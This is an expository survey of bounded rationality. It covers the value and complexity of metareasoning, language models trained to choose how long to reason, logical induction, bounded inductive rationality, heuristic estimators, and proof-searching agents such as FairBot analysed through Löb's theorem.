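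Deeper in the tree, the value of a move also depends on what the agent will be able to compute later. In an example from Sezener and Dayan, you choose between a room with two boxes and a room with five, then open one box and keep the money inside. If each box holds a random amount from $0 to $100, either room is worth $50 on average. But if you can look inside all the boxes in the room before choosing which to open, the room with two is worth about $67 and the room with five about $83. A program that values moves by their current averages would treat the two rooms as equal. Sezener and Dayan's programs can take later computations into account, and they outperformed several standard versions of tree search.

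### The cost of choosing computations well

Choosing the best computation is itself a computation, so metareasoning leads to the same regress as the search for a bounded-optimal program. Even one level of metareasoning can require too much computation. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm study three simple versions of the metareasoning problem and show that all are hard in the worst case.

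One version is about how to divide time between problems. In one example, a newspaper company has five hours of computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each extra hour would save in each city. It can save at most 2.5, by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4. This kind of problem is NP-complete, because a program may need to run for a long time on a city before it saves anything, and the company has to find a combination of cities that fits the time available. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if each extra hour on a city saves less than the one before.

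In another version, the agent decides which options to examine. For example, a robot can dig for gold at one site, silver at another or copper at a third, or not dig at all. It has 5 units of time for tests, which take 2 units for gold, 3 for silver and 2 for copper. It should test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver, since only gold would be better, and for copper if there isn't. With the probabilities in the example, this plan is worth about 2.28 on average, compared with 1.5 for digging without tests. Deciding which test to do first is NP-hard, even if each option needs at most one test and every result is worth −1, 0 or 1.

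In the hardest version, the agent has to identify the state of the world. Suppose a robot comes to a gap in the floor, which may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it knows the gap is a staircase, it can climb down, which is worth 2. If it knows the gap is a hole, it can jump across, which is worth 1. Otherwise it should walk away, which is worth 0. Dropping an object and listening can never identify the gap by itself, so if the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first and choose the second test according to what it hears, which is worth 5/12 on average. The myopic rule would check for a building first, but starting with any test other than the drop is worth at most 1/3 on average.

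Finding the best sequence of such tests is PSPACE-hard. The proof matches the robot's tests to the player's moves in the formula game against chance, and the random answers to chance's moves.

Conitzer and Sandholm say they do not intend these results as an argument against metareasoning. The results rule out a fast method that is always optimal, unless P = NP, but not methods that are usually fast or nearly optimal. Some versions of the metareasoning problem are also easier. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers an agent with one fixed planning program that finds an optimal plan in polynomial time. The agent has to decide when to let the program run and when to act. This problem can also be solved in polynomial time, though it is among the hardest in P, like the planning problem itself.

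### Information gain and weighted A*

The usual way to stop the regress is to choose computations by a rule that takes little computation to apply and that the agent does not reconsider. A popular rule is to pick the computation with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In *Search as Computation Allocation*, released in July 2026, Tuisov (2027) works out when this rule is justified.

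Information gain equals the myopic value if the final task is to give probabilities and the loss is log loss, which is −log of the probability given to the truth. For other tasks, maximising information gain can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a driver has time to look up one of two facts. A car park's entrance is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a wrong guess delays her by one minute. The main road is closed with probability 10%, and a wrong guess about that delays her by 100 minutes. Looking up the entrance gains 1 bit of information and saves half a minute on average. Looking up the road gains only 0.47 bits but saves ten minutes on average. Maximising information gain therefore saves her a twentieth of the time she could have saved, and this fraction gets smaller if a wrong guess about the entrance delays her less.

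Tuisov also proves a limit in one direction. If the loss depends only on the facts in question and is never more than L, then a computation that gains I units of information has a myopic value of at most

L · √(I/2),

where one bit is about 0.69 units. A computation that provides almost no information about those facts therefore can't be worth much on its own, although, like a single bit in the earlier example, it may make a later computation valuable.

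The same paper derives weighted A\*, a common method for finding cheap paths. For each partial path, the method adds the cost so far, g, to w times an estimate h of the remaining cost. It always extends the path with the lowest

g + w · h.

The derivation supposes that the agent already has a complete path of cost U and can examine one partial path before it has to decide. It assumes that:

- examining a partial path reveals the cost X of the best way to complete it;
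- X equals g + w·h plus a random error with the same distribution for every partial path;
- examining any partial path costs the same.

Examining a path then saves U − X if X is less than U, and nothing otherwise. The expected saving is highest when g + w·h is lowest, so the rule picks a computation with the highest myopic value. Suppose one partial path has g = 60 and h = 20, and a second has g = 30 and h = 45. With w = 1, which is ordinary A\*, the scores are 80 and 75, so the agent extends the second path. If estimates are usually half the true remaining cost, w should be 2. The scores are then 100 and 120, so the agent extends the first path.

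The first assumption is strong because, in practice, extending a path by one step rarely reveals the cost of completing it. The derivation also does not show why A\* finds a lowest-cost path. A\* guarantees this only if h never overestimates the remaining cost, and weighted A\* generally loses the guarantee when w is greater than 1.

### Learning a rule in advance

An agent that faces many similar decisions can learn from practice a rule for choosing computations. Callaway and colleagues note that the value of information from a computation lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information. Their program estimates it as a weighted average of these two values and the value of perfect information about only the facts the computation concerns. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the resources the computation uses. The program learns the weights by trial and error.

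They tested it on an agent that has to predict one of two outcomes and can first do up to 29 computations, each of which provides some evidence. The learned rule earned at most 5.19% less than the optimal policy, and on average 20.3% more than the myopic rule. But learning the weights took 1.25 million practice decisions (2,500 for each of 500 settings), so the rule is worth learning only if the agent will use it many times.

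### Language models that learn how long to reason

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each token takes computing time. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model with a reward based on the value of computation. The reward compares the probabilities the model assigns to answers before and after reasoning, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the number of tokens.

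*Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose between answering almost at once, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length. The reward for a correct answer started at 1.3 in the quickest mode and 1.2 in the brief mode, and fell with every token. After long reasoning, it was always 1. The quickest mode therefore gave the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, and the brief mode from there to about 3,000. Answers that exceeded a mode's limit counted as wrong.

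On 500 competition problems that were not in the training data, the trained model used 2,811 tokens on average, 41% fewer than the original model's 4,796. It answered 78.2% correctly, compared with 79.6% for the original. Models trained to use only one mode would need 27% more tokens to reach the same accuracy. The trained model used longer reasoning for harder problems, although it had never seen their difficulty ratings. It used 76% fewer tokens than the original on school-level word problems, but only 12% fewer on much harder competition problems, where nearly every question needs long reasoning.

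An earlier attempt with two modes failed on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model either solved a puzzle in about 300 tokens or failed even with more. Because longer reasoning barely helped on any puzzle, the model had nothing to learn from and settled on a single mode.

Kassenaar and colleagues tested only one small model, trained only on mathematics. Their model also picks its mode before it starts reasoning, whereas an optimal metalevel policy decides again after every result.

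Setting the same token limit for all problems can raise accuracy on some and lower it on others. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that training a model with a budget of 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 2.5 points on problems where it had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on problems where it had used between 2,048 and 4,095.

An agent can avoid some of these losses by starting small and doing more only if a check fails. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, tested this on 121 simulated edits to computer programs. Their method and the strongest alternative tested both completed every edit, but theirs did so at 85% lower cost. Its cost was 16% lower than that of a method that already adapted its effort to the task. These figures depend on their chosen cost formula, and the method needs a reliable way to check the result.

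## Assigning probabilities to statements not yet proved

To work out what a computation is worth, an agent needs probabilities for its possible results. In the earlier example with actions A and B, the agent gave B's two possible values equal probabilities before computing which was right. But if the agent already has all the data, only one result is possible, and standard probability theory does not allow the agent to be unsure of it.

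Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth follows from what one already knows, but which one has not worked out. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a program that can read another program's code, but may need some degree of confidence about what that program will do before finding a proof.

### Logical omniscience

The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this to the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the statement is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so it must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the same holds for its negation. The statement's probability must therefore be 1 or 0, and an agent has to calculate the digit to know which. More generally,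 a coherent agent (one that obeys the laws of probability) gives every provable statement probability 1, as if it already knew every theorem. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

A standard argument for coherence has the same requirement. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people with incoherent probabilities will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets certain to lose them money. Suppose you are willing to sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If the digit is a 7, anyone who has calculated it can buy the ticket and be certain of making 90 cents. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that only a logically omniscient agent can avoid every bet of this kind.

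I. J. Good, who later proposed Type II rationality, had recognised the problem by 1950. He suggested a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners, whose probabilities can change through thought alone. For example, a chess player's estimate of her chances changes as she calculates, although she sees nothing new on the board.

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that an implication should constrain a person's probabilities only once she knows about it. This lets her be unsure of the digit but gives no guidance on how unsure to be, so 10% and 99% are equally acceptable before she has calculated anything.

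In 1964 Haim Gaifman described the probabilities that an agent with unlimited time should assign to statements. They should be coherent, and the agent should become certain of a statement "for every x, …" once it has seen every instance confirmed. No computable method can approach probabilities that meet both requirements. In 2004 Gaifman proposed requiring limited agents to be coherent only within a restricted set of sentences.

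Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2013) that one cannot describe what an agent knows without considering how long it needs to answer questions. One of his examples is 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, the largest known prime when he wrote. The phrase "the first prime after 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also picks out exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually print it, yet nobody would say they know this prime. He argues this is because we have a fast way to calculate the digits of the first number but not the second. On this view, an agent can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing all the theorems, because deriving them takes too long.

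### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, combined these ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. They keep the betting argument but limit the bookmaker to polynomial time. Their definition has four parts:

- A deductive process issues a growing list of theorems. For example, on day n it might have issued every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n symbols.
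- A market gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so the price serves as a probability.
- A trader is a program that decides, in time polynomial in n, how many shares to buy or sell on day n. Its orders can depend on all prices so far, including that day's, as long as a small change in prices causes only a small change in the orders.
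- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

A logical inductor is a computable market that no such trader exploits.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares on day n by considering every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and every share it has bought or will buy is certain to gain 50 cents. This market is not a logical inductor, because the trader's possible losses are limited while its gains grow without bound.

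A trader can also profit from sentences that never appear on the list. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list, at least one of the two must be true in every remaining case, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader doesn't need to know which sentence is true, because the two prices add up to less than $1.

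### Constructing the prices

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues use to compute such prices has four steps:

1. **List the traders.** Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. Run each program up to its limit, and if it has not produced a valid order by then, let it trade nothing. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. **Limit their budgets.** For each trader and each whole number b, make a version that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars.
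3. **Combine them.** Add up the orders of all these versions, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the version of trader k with budget b. On day n, include only the first n traders.
4. **Set the prices.** Find prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The combined trader cannot lose more than $2, because the budgets multiplied by their weights add up to $2. If some trader on the list exploited the market, one of its budgeted versions would too, and the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of those gains. But step 4 limits the combined trader's gains to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. So no trader on the list exploits the market.

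The prices in step 4 exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used. The theorem is applied to a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at that price, or subtracts the number it would sell, and then keeps the result between 0 and 1. This rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain.

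Suppose the combined trader deals in one sentence and buys 10 · (0.7 − p) shares when the price is p, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.7 it trades nothing, so 0.7 is a fixed point. As with Nash's rule, repeated application may not reach the fixed point. Starting from 0.5, the price jumps to 1 and then alternates between 0 and 1. The algorithm instead goes through all lists of fractions, one at a time, and tries each as prices until one passes the test in step 4. This search must end because all prices close enough to the fixed point pass.

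Brouwer's theorem requires orders that change continuously with prices. The sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so a trader that bought one share below 50 cents and sold one otherwise would profit at any price. A continuous trader has to buy less and less as the price approaches the point where it switches to selling, and at that point it trades nothing.

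### What the prices achieve

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If it kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents each time. The limits are coherent probabilities. They are 1 for provable sentences, 0 for disprovable ones, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

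An agent can easily achieve coherence in the limit for provable sentences alone by giving every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof. A guarantee about prices before a proof appears is more useful. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on day n, approaches 1 as n grows. If this price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and then repeat the process. It would make at least 10 cents each time and never have more than a dollar at risk.

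Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. For any particular input n, running the program proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2, but this may take far more than n days. For large n, the probability assigned to the statement about input n is still close to 1 by day n.

The consistency statements behind Gödel's speed-up theorem are a more extreme case. For each n, φₙ is the statement that no proof of a contradiction in arithmetic has at most T(n) symbols. If arithmetic is consistent, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to φₙ approaches 1 as n grows, even when T(n) is a tower of n twos. The probability it assigns to the statement that arithmetic is consistent has a limit below 1, because that statement cannot be proved in arithmetic. Gaifman's second requirement would make this limit 1, so logical inductors do not meet it.

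Other statements have no pattern that an efficient program can find. Let φₙ say that the A(n)th digit of π is a 7, where A grows as fast as the function in Boolos's inference. Garrabrant and colleagues show that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.1 if one in ten of the statements is true and no polynomial-time method of selecting an infinite subset of them, even one that uses the market's prices, finds a subset with a different proportion of true statements. If the prices stayed at 8 cents, a trader could buy a share in each statement and make 2 cents on average. Once the deductive process settles a digit, the price of the statement about it moves towards 0 or 1. Both conditions are plausible for π, but nobody has proved them.

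Prices can also be sensible for sentences about their own prices. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents." If the price were clearly below 80 cents, χₙ would be true and underpriced, and if it were clearly above, χₙ would be false and overpriced. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

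A good price can look bad against the results. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in a group are either all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But a billion true sentences can be followed by ten billion false ones, so the share of true sentences never settles near one half.

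### Convergence without a usable rate

All these guarantees concern what happens as n grows without limit, and no algorithm can calculate how long an agent has to wait. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for every sentence φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. One could then decide whether a given φ is provable by running two searches in parallel. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for an ε for which the price is at most 1 − ε on some day later than the computed one. If φ is not provable, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches therefore always ends with the right answer, which contradicts the theorem of Church and Turing.

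Changing a market's prices on finitely many days also does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. A market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for the first million days can still satisfy the criterion. Because the guarantee ignores any finite delay, a bounded agent cannot use it to judge whether today's prices are any good. The constant factor in Levin search creates the same problem.

The algorithm is also far too slow to run. If the combined trader deals in 20 sentences and the search considers prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists of prices, and the algorithm may have to test each against up to a million ways of assigning true or false to the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call their solution "ultimately impractical" and compare it to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the source of AIXI's weights. That theory is incomputable, but many practical methods that combine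 predictions have the same basic form. They suggest trying a small set of fast traders on a limited subject and finding approximate prices with standard methods, but leave open whether this would work well.

### From prices to decisions

An agent with good probabilities may still make bad decisions. One reason is that a logical inductor cannot focus its computing time on the statements a decision depends on, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It therefore does nothing like the metareasoning in the previous section.

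A second problem arises when an agent uses the market's prices to choose its own actions. Suppose it can press one of two buttons each day. The left button pays 0.5 and the right one pays 0.9, but the prices imply that the right one would pay nothing, so the agent always presses the left. A trader who knows better can bet on what the right button would pay if pressed, but the bet is called off whenever the agent presses the left one. Nobody makes money by correcting the error, so it can last forever.

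Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer addressed this problem in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) by judging decisions directly. Their agent faces a long series of decision problems. In each round it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent has to meet two conditions:

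- It does not overestimate. On average over all rounds so far, its estimates exceed its rewards by an amount that shrinks to zero or is negative.
- It tests promising hypotheses. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate and the agent keeps rejecting it, then the agent must also have followed it in infinitely many other rounds, and the total by which its promises exceeded its rewards must grow without limit.

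An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Its bid becomes the agent's estimate. Each hypothesis also receives small allowances, which add up without limit over time, but the average amount paid out per round to all hypotheses combined shrinks to zero.

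The first condition holds because no account can go below zero. The bids can therefore exceed the rewards by at most the total allowances, which are negligible per round in the long run. For the second condition, suppose the agent rejects a hypothesis that promised more than the winning bid. The hypothesis would have won if it could have afforded to bid that much, so its balance must be below 1. If this happens after the hypothesis has received 1,000 in allowances, it must have lost more than 999 in the rounds it won.

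In the button example, some hypothesis recommends the right button and promises 0.9. It saves its allowances until it can outbid the others. When it wins, it gets its 0.9 back, so it can bid 0.9 again in the next round, and the agent soon presses the right button almost every day.

By the same reasoning, if a hypothesis always promises a reward of 0.9 and the agent gets that reward whenever it follows the hypothesis, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least 0.9, and because it does not overestimate, its average reward approaches at least 0.9. Oesterheld and his colleagues also show that their agents learn to value unpredictable bets at their average reward. Given a choice between 0.8 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 unless a remote digit of π is a 7, the agent learns to take the ticket, provided no efficient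 hypothesis can predict the digits. A hypothesis that promises 0.95 for the ticket loses 0.05 per round on average and runs out of money.

These results require many rounds, and like logical induction, the theory guarantees nothing about any particular round. The auction credits a hypothesis only with rewards from the rounds it wins, so a plan that gives up reward now for more later looks like a broken promise. The agent also has to try any option that some hypothesis keeps recommending with a high enough promise, which is a bad policy if one of the options causes permanent damage.

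### Optimal estimators

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) considers a function f that is hard to compute and a probability distribution over its inputs. A polynomial-time estimator is optimal if no other one has a noticeably smaller average squared error, where the permitted difference shrinks as the inputs get longer. For example, let f give one secret bit of an encrypted message, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The encrypted text determines the bit, but if the encryption is secure, no efficient program can do noticeably better than always answering ½, so that answer is optimal. Kosoy and Appel show that optimal estimates behave much like expected values, in that adding optimal estimates of two quantities gives an optimal estimate of their sum. An optimal estimator only has to do well on average over the chosen distribution, whereas a logical inductor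 has to do well on every efficiently generated sequence of statements. An optimal estimator may also be hard to find, because some of the existence theorems let the estimator use extra advice for each input length without providing an efficient way to compute that advice.

### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming that two things are independent unless they know of a connection. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If the primality of x and of x + 2 were independent, there would be about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 2. But x + 2 is odd whenever x is, and whether x is divisible by 3, 5 or another small prime also affects whether x + 2 is. Accounting for these connections raises the estimate to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric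 Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, asks whether an algorithm could reason this way in general. Such an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, would take a quantity and a list of arguments about it and return an estimate. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by pointing out a connection it missed, so further arguments could change the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties that a heuristic estimator should have, but they found no algorithm with all of them.

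In 2025 the center proposed a more precise conjecture about when a surprising fact must have an explanation. Take a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits, and ask whether any input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so a random circuit should have about 2ⁿ that do, or about a million for n = 20. A circuit with none would be an enormous coincidence unless something in its structure explained it. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker accepts a short explanation for every circuit with none, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, because each circuit with none then has a short proof of that fact. If NP ≠ coNP, the explanations may have to be weaker than proofs, which the conjecture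 permits because the checker can be wrong about a few circuits.

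## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

An agent can also do without probabilities and act only on what it has proved, as the Gödel machine does when it rewrites its code. Suppose an agent knows its own source code and the code of the program that gives it rewards. For each action a, it searches for proofs, at most k symbols long, of statements of the form "if I do a, I get u". It then takes the action for which it has proved the highest value of u. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev proposed agents of this kind in 2010. Such an agent has to reason about actions it will not take, and this reasoning can lead to serious errors.

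### The five-and-ten problem

A $5 note and a $10 note lie on a table, and the agent may take one of them. Some agents that search for proofs will take the $5, even though it is easy to prove from the reward program's code that taking the $10 yields $10.

The trouble arises because, in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true simply because the agent does not take the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

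Suppose the agent first looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, of any statement that implies the $5 is worth more than the $10, as S does. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If S has a proof that short, the agent takes the $5, which makes both halves of S true. We still need to show that such a proof exists.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that there is, at least when proofs can have any length. The notation □φ means that φ has a proof in a fixed system that includes ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if the system proves "if □φ, then φ", it also proves φ.

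A reliable system cannot prove "if □φ, then φ" for every φ, even though this only expresses trust in its own proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If the system could prove that the hypothesis is true if provable, it could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. As Levine notes, taking a contradiction as φ gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

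The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if □ψ, then φ":

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. The system can check this proof, so it can also prove □ψ. Together, ψ and □ψ give a proof of φ.
2. By assumption, φ is true if it has a proof. So if ψ has a proof, then φ is true.
3. The last sentence of step 2 is equivalent to ψ, so steps 1 and 2 prove ψ.
4. So ψ has a proof, and by step 2, φ is true. The system can carry out this whole argument, so it proves φ.

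A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that S has a proof of at most k symbols if k is large enough. The agent finds a proof that the $5 is worth more and takes the $5. With a very small k, it would have found no such proof and taken the $10.

The order of the search matters. Suppose the agent instead acts on the first comparison it proves, and it proves the obvious one, $5 against $10, before any other. It then takes the $10, so S is false and a sound system cannot prove it. Löb's theorem does not apply, because a proof of S would no longer make the agent take the $5.

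### Acting against proofs about one's own action

An agent can protect itself with a rule known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before it compares any values, it searches for a proof of at most K symbols that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Taking the action would make the proved statement false, so if the proof system is sound, the agent never finds such a proof.

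The rule also excludes the misleading proofs. Suppose there were a proof that taking the $10 yields $0. Combining it with the short proof that taking the $10 yields $10 would give a proof that the agent does not take the $10. If this proof had at most K symbols, the agent would find it and take the $10, making the proof's conclusion false, which is impossible in a sound system. So if K is somewhat larger than the limit for the second search, the agent finds only the correct values and takes the $10.

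An agent that collects every proof up to its limit and takes the action with the highest proven value has similar protection without a separate rule. If it found a proof that it will not take the $5, a few more lines would prove that taking the $5 yields a million dollars. The agent would then take the $5, which would make the first proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore has no such proof short enough for the extra lines to fit within the limit.

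Both methods depend on the soundness of the proof system, which the agent cannot prove within that system. The rule is dangerous if the agent's description of the world contains a mistake. For example, a faulty proof that the agent will not press a self-destruct button would make the agent press it.

The rule also protects only against proofs within the length limit. A complete record of the agent's run proves that it takes the $10, and therefore that taking the $5 would yield any amount you like. This record is too long for the agent to find, but another program with a larger limit could find it and draw useless conclusions about the value of the agent's other options. The rule also does not help if the agent cannot prove an action's outcome within the limit.

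### An agent that simulates its predictor

In 2010 Gary Drescher described a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when someone has predicted your choice. In his variant, more computing power leaves an agent worse off even though its proofs are not misleading. The agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor has found a proof, of at most N symbols, that the agent will take only the opaque box. Otherwise it is empty.

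Suppose first that the agent's search is short enough that a full record of it fits within N symbols. If the agent takes only the opaque box, this record proves that it does, so the predictor finds a proof and the box is full. The agent can make this argument without knowing its own choice, so it can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It cannot find a proof that taking both yields $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take both, and the box would be full only if the predictor had proved something false. So the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

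If the agent's limit is large enough for it to write out the predictor's entire search, it can prove whether the box is full. If the box were full, the agent would prove that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, and would take both. The predictor would then have proved a false statement, so the box must be empty. The agent therefore proves that taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000, and it takes both.

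Playing chicken does not help, because the stronger agent's values are correct. The agent would do better if it reasoned like the weaker agent and did not work through the predictor's search. But before knowing the facts, it would have to decide which ones not to work out. Ordinary metareasoning does not support this, because it assumes that the only downside of information is the effort of computing it.

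### Programs that read each other's code

Proof search can also improve results when agents reason about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With Critch's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

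In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version where the players are programs that read each other's source code before they move. Suppose two designers submit the same program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The two copies cooperate, and a designer who switches to any other program lowers her payoff from 2 to at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium between designers. But adding even a comment to one copy's code makes both programs defect.

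In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky analysed a more robust program called FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected the proof searches to fail and both programs to defect.

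Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, so φ is true. The proof system can verify this from the two programs' code, so it proves "if □φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ, and the two programs find the proof.

Proof search can also lead agents to defect against each other. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots with large enough search limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection exchanged.

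Another of their programs, DIMCID, resembles the agent in the five-and-ten problem. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that DIMCID defects even against a program that always cooperates. Critch and colleagues had set this case as an easy exercise, with cooperation as the answer. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, because the premise "I cooperate" would be false, and DIMCID would then defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent if its limit is large enough. Against FairBot it gets 1 instead of 2.

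### FairBot with a limit of k symbols

The original FairBot searches forever if its opponent defects, so no real agent can use it. Critch defined FairBotₖ, which searches only for proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. The argument above does not work for FairBotₖ, because Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but not that it has at most k symbols.

Critch therefore proved a bounded version of the theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then there is some threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for all k above k̂. The theorem has these conditions:

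- The system can represent every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations, so a proof need not repeat a long number.
- If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, the system can prove this fact in at most E(k) symbols, for some computable function E.
- f(k) grows faster than E(c · log k), for every constant c.

Critch expected E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in systems designed for easy checking. In that case, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

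For two copies of FairBotₖ, let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate and take f(k) = k. Choose g(k) well above log k and well below k. When k is a million, for example, log₂ k is about 20 and g(k) could be about 4,500. Let ψ(k) be equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The proof follows the four steps of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Adding a proof of this fact, which takes at most E(g(k)) symbols, gives a proof of p(k). If k is large enough, the whole proof has fewer than k symbols.
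2. Each FairBotₖ finds this proof and cooperates, so p(k) is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove ψ(k) for all large k at once. This general proof has some fixed length n. To prove ψ(k) for one particular k, the system only has to fill in the number, which gives a proof of about 2n + log k symbols.
4. For large k, this is less than g(k). The assumption in step 1 is then true, so the two programs cooperate.

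The general proof keeps the length under control because one argument covers every limit above the threshold, so the programs do not have to go through an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Critch also proved that two different programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, provided both limits are large enough. Each program has to search further when its opponent's code is longer.

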